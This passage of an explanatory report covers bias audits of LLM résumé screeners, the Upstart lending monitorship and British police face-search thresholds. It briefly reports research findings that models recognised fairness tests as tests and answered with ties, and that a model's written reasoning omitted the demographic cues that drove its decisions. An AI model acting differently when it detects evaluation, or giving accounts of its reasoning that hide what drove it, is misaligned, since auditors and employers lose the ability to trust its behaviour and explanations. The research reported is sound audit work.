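The value here is about 186, and a value above 3.84 would occur less than one time in twenty if neither name had an advantage. When the gap is small, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n, which gives 0.3 points. Gao and colleagues got almost the same range, 1.8 to 2.4 points, by drawing thousands of random samples of the advertisements and recalculating the gap each time. Their method accounts for four pairs sharing each advertisement.

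Small tests can easily miss a gap of this size. If a vendor ran 1,000 pairs and the model gave different answers within a pair as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be compatible with a gap as large as the one in the experiment on human employers.

A gap near zero can also hide a lot of inconsistency. GPT-oss-120b, a 2025 model, accepted only about 13% of candidates. In 1,382 pairs it accepted only the white-named candidate and in 1,421 only the Black-named one, so the two nearly cancel out. But about 44% of the white-named candidates it accepted were rejected under the other name, and the share was similar in reverse. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer identical requests differently. A tester should repeat requests to measure how often this happens. *Bias in the Tails* (2026)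 treats this kind of inconsistency as a harm in itself, because people can lose out arbitrarily even when no group does worse on average.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The best-known early study, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. (Kyra Wilson is not the Wilson who audited pymetrics.) A screening tool can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the study used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions, with more than three million combinations across different names and roles.

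The models favored white-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, a figure cited in Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025). They never favored Black men's names over white men's, according to a news release from the University of Washington (2024). These figures show how often one group was favored, not by how much. They also come from models that rank texts by similarity, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot that reads a résumé and gives an opinion.

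Gao and colleagues tested models of the second kind, and the direction of bias changed with the model's age. These are five of their 14 models:

| Model | Released | Answered yes (race test) | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | not significant | 5.80 for women |
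| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | not significant | not significant |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They did not test this, and their comparison includes only one earlier model, which accepted nine candidates in ten.

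Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Llama's 3-point gap, the largest by race, gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap by sex gives a ratio of about 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold, partly because the model accepted so few people that the gap was large in proportion.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after the same correction that Bommasani and colleagues used for pymetrics. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names and applicants with white names at rates within about half a percentage point of each other.

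A null result means little if the test could not have detected bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the medical rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They also used only 12 base résumés, all synthetic, with short and simple prompts. The short prompts are a serious limitation because earlier models had also looked fair under them.

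### How the prompt and the question change the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple test in which models showed little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

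Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias remained after the researchers deleted what seemed a likely cause, the praise of diversity in the text from Meta's careers page. Asking for a short explanation before each answer removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

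An employer who reviewed the written reasons for each rejection would not have detected the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model itself. While a model reads a text, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared average activations for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find the direction u in which they differed. They then moved every new activation v to the midpoint m between the two groups:

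v′ = v − (v · u − m) × u

This method kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested. One side effect was that Gemma-3 12B, a small model, accepted 67% of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 54%. The method requires access to a model's internals, which a vendor that rents a commercial model from another company usually lacks.

The output a tester measures can matter as much as the prompt. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' interview test, but its salary estimates were $899 higher on average for the male versions.

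The two results for GPT-4o-mini are not perfectly comparable, because Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. A female version might describe the candidate as "empathetic" and a male one as "decisive". When the researchers gave both versions the same adjectives, some models still suggested a higher salary for the version with a male name, title and pronouns. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap. Even so, an auditor who tested only interview decisions would have learned little about whether the same model suggested lower pay for women.

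### Choosing the names and the order

The choice of names, a common worry among testers, may have little effect on the results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found that three lists of names with little overlap changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The study covered 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice.

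The type of cue made much more difference. When the researchers conveyed race through African American dialect instead of a name, the correlation with other cues fell to about 0.49. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others. The study did not cover hiring, but a vendor that tests only names has no good basis for claims about race in general. Names also suggest social class, so even a clear difference between two names may not be due to race alone.

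A simple side-by-side test can also fail because the model may recognise it as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications with different names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the task was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A tie is therefore weak evidence of how the model would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

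The researchers got usable rankings by mixing applications of different quality, which made the comparison less obvious. In these rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this effect of order for racial bias, so testers need to vary the order.

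### A neutral model that cannot judge résumés

A screener that gave everyone the same score would pass any counterfactual test. In 2025, Webster tested the free versions of eight chatbot services to see how close real products come to this. Some services offered both a fast and a slow model, which made 13 variants.

The first experiment was a conventional bias test. Webster wrote three résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager, and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters scored them 76, 55 and 33 on average. Webster then added 18 names that signalled Black, Hispanic or white men and women, and asked each chatbot for a score from 1 to 100. He used a version with the name removed as the baseline.

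The results followed no common pattern. Google's fast Gemini model scored the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whatever the name. For the HR résumé, it deducted about 15 points for white men and three to six for everyone else. Anthropic's Claude scored the finance résumé higher with a name than without one. The fast version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed almost perfectly neutral. Adding a name did not change its average score for the finance or HR résumé, and for the weak résumé the change was always less than five points.

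Webster then tested whether the chatbots could recognise a suitable candidate, removing the names and submitting each résumé for all three jobs, not just the one it was written for. In a further test, the chatbots scored résumés for the finance job from two service workers with no relevant experience. One résumé was plain and well written, while the other was full of out-of-place financial terms, for example in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital.

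| | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to the HR résumé's score from adding a name | 1.6 points | 0 points |
| HR résumé, scored for the HR job | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud résumé, scored for the HR job | 61 | 92 |
| Finance résumé, scored for the HR job | 24 | 89 |
| Share of variation in scores explained by whether résumé and job matched | 79% | 0% |
| Extra points for misplaced financial terms | 0 | 77 |

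A buyer who looked only at the bias test might have chosen Grok, but it scored a call-centre manager as highly for the HR job as someone with a career in HR. Grok seems to have relied heavily on vocabulary. Its scores were not random, since it gave the plain service worker only 15 for the finance job, and it gave the résumé with the misplaced terms 92.

Webster concludes that buyers should ask for evidence of competence as well as fairness. A mismatched résumé and a keyword test are easy ways to start, but they detect only severe failures. A model could pass both and still be poor at predicting who will do well in a job. The study was also small, with three résumés, and it tested consumer chatbots, which may behave differently from the products vendors build on the same models.

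*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into the bias test itself by including unqualified candidates as well as qualified ones. A test with only qualified candidates could catch a cue that wrongly lowers someone's rank, but not one that wrongly puts an unqualified person on the shortlist. Most of the paper's authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

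### What a name test leaves out

A counterfactual test can show that a model responds directly to a cue, but not that groups will fare equally, because real applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a model ignores names but recommends 60% of people with an unbroken work history and 20% of people with a gap. If 70% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have an unbroken history, the model recommends 48% of the men and 36% of the women. Changing a name from Michael to Michelle never changes a decision, but the impact ratio is 0.75.

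*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) found this limit in census and criminal justice data. The method rescored each person after setting race, sex and similar features to the advantaged group's values, and flagged any decision that changed. Correcting those decisions narrowed the disparities considerably, but not enough to meet the four-fifths threshold, because features that counted as merit were also correlated with group membership.

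Removing names does not make a résumé anonymous. Karvonen and Marks took names off résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Some models favoured the graduates of Black colleges by several points. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research which found that the prose of résumés without names still revealed demographic identity to nine models. A tool that hides names could automatically pass a test that changes only the name while still responding to these cues.

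The buyer's settings matter too. A small shift in a score changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, which each employer sets. Employers may also write their own instructions or add a company description, and adding a description was enough to create bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests".

### When the model changes

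A vendor can replace the language model inside its product without changing the product's name. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and found a racial gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names in the first, 0.6 points in favour of Black names in the second, and no detectable gap in the third. A certificate based on any of these models would have been wrong about at least one of the others. Versions on sale at the same time can also differ. Webster found that Gemini's slow model scored the weak résumé nearly 30 points lower than its fast model did.

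New York City requires an audit only once a year, and the published audits often gave no version number. A vendor could therefore switch models a month after an audit and leave its customers posting results for software they no longer use. Only a new test would show whether the update made the tool more biased.

Language models are easier to retest than human employers. Gao and colleagues' race test needed about 48,000 one-word answers from each model and did not require waiting for callbacks. A vendor could run a similar test before every release. Yashwant and colleagues automate the whole process by having language models write the test résumés because, they say, manual audits are too slow for how often companies retrain their systems. This adds a risk that the model writing the résumés will change a candidate's apparent qualifications along with the demographic cue.

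Their system also grades each result as "pass", "investigate" or "fail" under two sets of thresholds, a strict one for researchers and a more relaxed one for executives and lawyers. The reports clearly label the relaxed version, but a customer told only that the latest release passed would need to ask which set the vendor used.

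## Upstart: an outside monitor searches for a fairer lending model

In 2020 an advocacy group tested Upstart, an online lending platform, by changing the applicant's college. Researchers later tested language models in a similar way by changing the applicant's name. The resulting dispute over Upstart led the company to let an outside law firm retrain its lending model in many versions, looking for one that would narrow the approval gap for Black applicants with little loss of accuracy. The firm found a candidate, but Upstart rejected the firm's standard for how accurate an alternative had to be, and the project ended in 2024 without agreement.

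Upstart's model decides who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and partner banks and investors supply most of the money. In 2021 the banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit.

### How Upstart came to accept a monitor

From its launch in 2014, Upstart's lending platform used applicants' education as well as their credit records. The company said this helped people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student debt, published Upstart's loan quotes for a made-up 24-year-old New Yorker refinancing $30,000 of student debt. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a New York University graduate with the same income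 and savings. A graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more than the NYU graduate.

Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which both the model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed. It attributed about half of the price differences to those changes, which left the rest unexplained. The group disputed that the changes affected its findings.

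Upstart already had something like official clearance. In 2017 the CFPB had told the company in a "no-action letter" that the agency had no present intention of bringing a fair-lending case over the model. Two years later the agency wrote that Upstart's own tests showed no disparities requiring further analysis under a confidential compliance plan. It also reported that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, but it had not replicated that figure.

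In December 2020, Upstart agreed to accept the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The agreement followed letters from Democratic senators and talks with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. It required Upstart to give the monitor the data and documents it needed, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) posted it online. Relman Colfax worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and BLDS, a statistical consultancy, and published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first, in April 2021, covered the background, the second, in November 2021, the method, and the third, in September 2022, the search for alternatives. The final report followed in March 2024.

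Before testing began, Upstart switched the model from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also added an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so it could not say whether the changes had helped.

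### Estimating race from a name and address

Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so the monitor had to work with estimates, which Upstart supplied. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where the person lives:

P(race, given surname and area) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(area, given race)

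Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or about 67%. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames do not vary by neighbourhood.

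Relman Colfax weighted each applicant by their probability of belonging to each racial group instead of assigning them to the most likely one. An applicant with a 67% chance of being Black counted as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. This keeps applicants whose race is unclear in the analysis, but it can make a disparity look smaller than it is.

For example, suppose a lender approves 40% of Black and 50% of white applicants, a true impact ratio of 0.80. Names and addresses suggest an 80% chance of being Black for half of the applicants and a 20% chance for the other half, and both estimates are right on average. The lender approves 42% of the first half and 48% of the second, so the weighted calculation gives approval rates of 43.2% for Black applicants and 46.8% for white ones. The measured ratio is 0.92, because each group's figure includes many people from the other group.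 The error would disappear if Black and white applicants with the same estimate were approved at equal rates, and the measured ratio would be too low if the Black applicants were approved more often.

The method is too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, so Relman Colfax did not test for disparities against them. Sex was easier to estimate, from first names, and applicants had given their dates of birth. Lenders therefore have an estimate for nearly everyone, unlike employers in New York City's bias audits, but a ratio just above a threshold is weak reassurance when it is based on estimates.

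### Gaps in approvals and prices

The monitor calculated impact ratios for approvals by comparing each group with a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants or men, instead of the group with the highest approval rate. It investigated any statistically significant gap with a ratio below 0.90. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and Relman Colfax argued that a lender can rebuild and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test.

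Interest rates need a different measure, because everyone who gets an offer has one:

Standardised difference = (group's average rate − comparison group's average rate) ÷ standard deviation of all rates

If Black borrowers paid 22% on average and white borrowers 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the gap would be 0.25 standard deviations. The monitor investigated only gaps above 0.30, so this one would not have prompted an investigation.

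In early 2021, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women's ratio was also below 1, but not by enough to trigger a search, and Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did better than their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female borrowers paid somewhat higher rates, but these gaps were all under 0.30. Data from early 2022 still showed the approval gap for Black applicants.

Upstart's model predicts the risk that a borrower will default or repay early, software turns that risk into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum. A bank with a low maximum will reject more high-risk applicants, while one with a high maximum will lend to them at a higher price. The same model can therefore produce a larger approval gap at one bank and a larger price gap at another.

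The monitor, Relman Colfax, was not yet asking whether the gap was justified, so it did not adjust for differences in income or credit history, though a lender might object that this compares unlike applicants. Adjusting for a credit score would have meant assuming that no fairer way of measuring risk existed. The monitor therefore treated a large gap as a reason to search for another model, not as proof of illegal discrimination.

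It also checked whether any single input was standing in for race, sex or age, and found no evidence of this. The test could not rule out that combinations of inputs were doing so inside the model.

Upstart responded to the findings by calling the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The company said its model was among the fairest on the market.

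### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The monitor used an automated search to look for a less discriminatory alternative:

1. Choose a subset of the model's input variables and leave out the rest.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns.
3. Retrain the model on past loans.
4. Measure its prediction error and its gaps between groups.
5. Repeat with other combinations.

Relman Colfax would not recommend a model that created a large new gap for another group or became much less accurate for any group. It did accept small losses. In its example, a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 could still qualify even if it lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

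The 2022 report concentrates on two of the resulting models:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Raised to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Misses more of them, but wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

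Relman Colfax withheld the approval ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so outsiders cannot tell how much either model would have narrowed the gap.

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were correct, although it had predicted too many defaults on older loans. The training data also covered only people who had received loans. If an earlier version had rejected someone who would have repaid, no record would show the mistake, so neither the existing model nor the new ones could learn from it.

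Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the original model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead advised Upstart to use the same method on its current model and future updates.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart accepted most of this advice. It agreed to test for disparities before every update and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. But it rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough.

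The two sides used the same error measure in different ways. To see how well a model predicts, Upstart splits its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. These invented results show how the rules can conflict:

| Prediction error | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
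| Existing model | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative | 104 | 126 | 95 | 115 | 135 | 115 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varied. Here the standard deviation of that error is 15.8, so the standard error of the average is 15.8 ÷ √5, or about 7. The alternative's average error of 115 is within 7 points of the existing model's 110, so the alternative qualifies. Upstart compared the models on each part. The alternative is worse every time by nearly the same amount, and the standard error of that difference is only 0.3, so by Upstart's rule the alternative is clearly less accurate.

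Upstart's test is better for finding out whether a difference is real, because it compares both models on the same easy and hard loans. A lender whose results vary by 7 points between batches still loses if a new model makes every batch 5 points worse. Upstart also normally required a gain of at least one point before updating a model, so it had some reason to think that 4.8 points mattered. It argued that it depends on accuracy more than a bank does, because investors will take their money elsewhere if its predictions are poor.

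But a real difference can be too small to matter. With enough data, Upstart's test would detect a loss of a hundredth of a point. The existing model was also built to minimize this error measure, so a fairer one will usually do slightly worse. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that if lenders insist on equal accuracy, they will rarely adopt an alternative and the testing could become "window-dressing". It said some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than it had proposed.

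The monitor also had some evidence that small differences in accuracy fade over time. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to decide which variables to remove.

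The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the amount of accuracy a lender must give up depends on how many times it runs the test. With five parts, the rule allowed a loss of 10 points for Upstart's real model. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart used, it would have allowed about 5 points. Model 2 qualified either way.

Better statistics would not have ended the dispute. Suppose a lending programme earns $10 million a year, and a fairer model would reduce this by 3.6%, or $360,000, while allowing 400 more Black applicants to borrow. Each additional loan would cost $900 in lost profit, and people who agreed on these figures could still disagree about whether that is reasonable. The answer also depends on who bears the cost. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so Model 2 would have raised Upstart's revenue while its banks and investors could expect lower profits.

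Under the credit rules of the time, a lender could be liable if less discriminatory means would "reasonably" serve its business need equally well. Courts had not decided how much accuracy, if any, a lender had to give up under this standard. Relman Colfax thought a court might well accept its approach, but conceded that a court could side with Upstart.

Upstart offered two other ways to reduce the gap. One was adversarial debiasing, a method it had developed that uses a second model to detect and reduce disparities in the lending model during training. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use it mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. In a joint statement on Upstart's website, the parties noted that the monitor had not validated Upstart's claims about the results. The other was a special purpose credit programme that would have offered lower rates to applicants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods.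 The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme, without judging its merits.

### What the search added to a pass-or-fail test

An auditor who applied the monitor's 0.90 threshold would have failed Upstart's model. One who used the four-fifths rule might have passed it, but readers can't check this from the public reports. Neither result would have shown whether Upstart could reduce the gap. Relman Colfax built alternative models to establish that a smaller gap was possible, and estimated the downsides and who would bear them. If a thorough search like this finds no comparable model, the lender has better evidence for keeping the one it has.

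The search was slow and labour-intensive, partly because of the safeguards needed to protect Upstart's data. Relman Colfax did not examine marketing, which affects who applies, or how Upstart's partners treated borrowers afterwards. It stated that it was not judging whether Upstart complied with the law. A vendor could not honestly shorten these reports to "passed", but it could truthfully advertise that it had adopted "nearly all" of an independent monitor's recommendations without disclosing that it had not adopted the most important one.

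### US credit law after the 2026 rule change

When Upstart accepted the monitor, the threat of a disparate-impact case gave lenders a reason to look for alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The 2025 executive order that led the EEOC to stop enforcing disparate impact also applied to credit rules, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains.

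According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026 after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the act does not provide for the effects test. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but under the new rule a lender has no duty to replace an accurate model just because a fairer one exists.

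The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes run by for-profit lenders, the approach Upstart had proposed. In June the CFPB withdrew its earlier guidance on such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

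The CFPB has said its rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home loans, or state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. A bank that uses one model nationwide may therefore still need to test it, even for personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover.

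Courts could also restore the old standard. Two fair-housing groups and two testing firms, SolasAI and BLDS, sued the CFPB in May 2026. BLDS had been the monitor's statistical consultant. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second case in October, with the Legal Defense Fund among their lawyers.

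Lenders can commission these searches privately, so it is hard to tell how many still do. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the change would affect the firms lenders hire to check their compliance, and two such firms have sued. State law, home lending and the chance of a reversal in court all give banks a reason to keep testing. But a bank that buys a model for personal loans now has less legal reason to ask the vendor for a fairer version, particularly if that version would reduce its profits. Upstart promised in 2024 to keep searching for alternatives, but the agreement that let Relman Colfax check this has ended.

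## British police face searches: an independent test and a threshold set by the buyer

British police could narrow a racial gap in their face searches by changing one setting, whereas Upstart would have needed a different model to narrow its approval gap. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software they used to search custody photographs produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. They raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the disparity. A month later they reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

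### How the police search for a face

The photographs are in the Police National Database, which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides to police forces across the country. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, and software from the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million images of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that after an upgrade in 2021, use grew from nearly 20,000 searches that year to 85,000 in 2022.

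The software returns a list of candidates, best match first. One setting limits the length of the list, and another, the threshold, determines how similar a photograph must be to appear on it. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on the match.

A false match therefore harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about. Many people in the database have no conviction. In 2021 the biometrics commissioner found that forces kept most custody images indefinitely, whatever the outcome of the case.

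### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers photographed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some pictures imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary shots taken indoors and outdoors. For the database, they used about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

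They then ran two kinds of search:

- In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. The share that found it is the true positive rate.
- In 3,914 searches, it did not, so every candidate was wrong. The share that returned anyone above the threshold is the false positive rate.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the person is not in the database at all. The laboratory therefore measured both rates at several thresholds:

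| | False positives at 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | True positives at 0.8 | True positives at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
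| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The false positive rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties but 0.1% for those over 41.

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from the Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, repeated a widely quoted comparison that false positives were 100 times as likely for Asian faces as for white ones at certain settings. That ratio, 4.0% divided by 0.04%, is very imprecise because the white figure probably rests on a single false match. The 168 white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 searches, and 0.04% of 1,600 is less than one. The gap itself is not in doubt, since chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

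### What changes when the threshold rises

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the false positive rate from 51.0% to 5.5% for Black volunteers and from 11.6% to 0.04% for white volunteers. The gap between the two rates shrank from 39 percentage points to about five, while their ratio grew from about four to more than 100. The ratio alone is again misleading, because the change spared far more Black people than white people from a false match.

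At 0.9 the software produced no false positives for anyone, but it now missed people who were in the database, Black people most often. If the police searched for 1,000 Black people who are in the database and 1,000 who are not, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 would prevent 55 searches from returning an innocent person and lose 123 correct matches. For the same numbers of white people, the change would prevent fewer than one false result and lose 74 correct matches.

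A setting of 0.85, between the two, gives a better trade-off. At that setting, the false positive rate for Black volunteers was 0.6% and the true positive rate was 96.8%. Compared with 0.8, the police would avoid 49 of the 55 false results and lose only 24 correct matches.

Whether a threshold of 0.85 counts as unbiased depends on the criterion. The laboratory considered a system equitable if differences between groups were absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. At 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant. But the test included only 60 Black women. Significant differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample, so a vendor could pass this criterion more easily by testing fewer people.

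### Differences between the test and real searches

The Home Office reported that at the threshold police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, would disclose the threshold. It was probably about 0.8 or lower, a rough guess based on the laboratory's true positive rates of 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8.

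The error rates at that setting may be very different in practice, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. In the approximation for large searches used earlier for NIST's tests, a false positive rate of 0.2% on 180,000 photographs becomes about 19% on 19 million:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.19

This assumes that the additional photographs resemble those in the test, but they do not. Black women made up a sixth of the test database, but only about 1% of arrests of people from these six groups between 2020 and 2022. Most false matches are to people from the same group as the person in the picture, so a database with relatively few Black women gives fewer chances of a false match to one of them. The gap in real searches could therefore be smaller than in the test, even if false matches are more common overall.

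The laboratory noted that the choice of people to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm does. It recalculated its results at the 0.7 threshold as if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Black women would then make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, and white men 29%, although white men account for about 69% of the arrests.

The volunteers' photographs were also much better than most CCTV images. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had even searched with composite images, a modern version of the police sketch. Poor pictures can change the scores of both true and false matches, and the laboratory warned that users might need to adjust the threshold when searching with such pictures.

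### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

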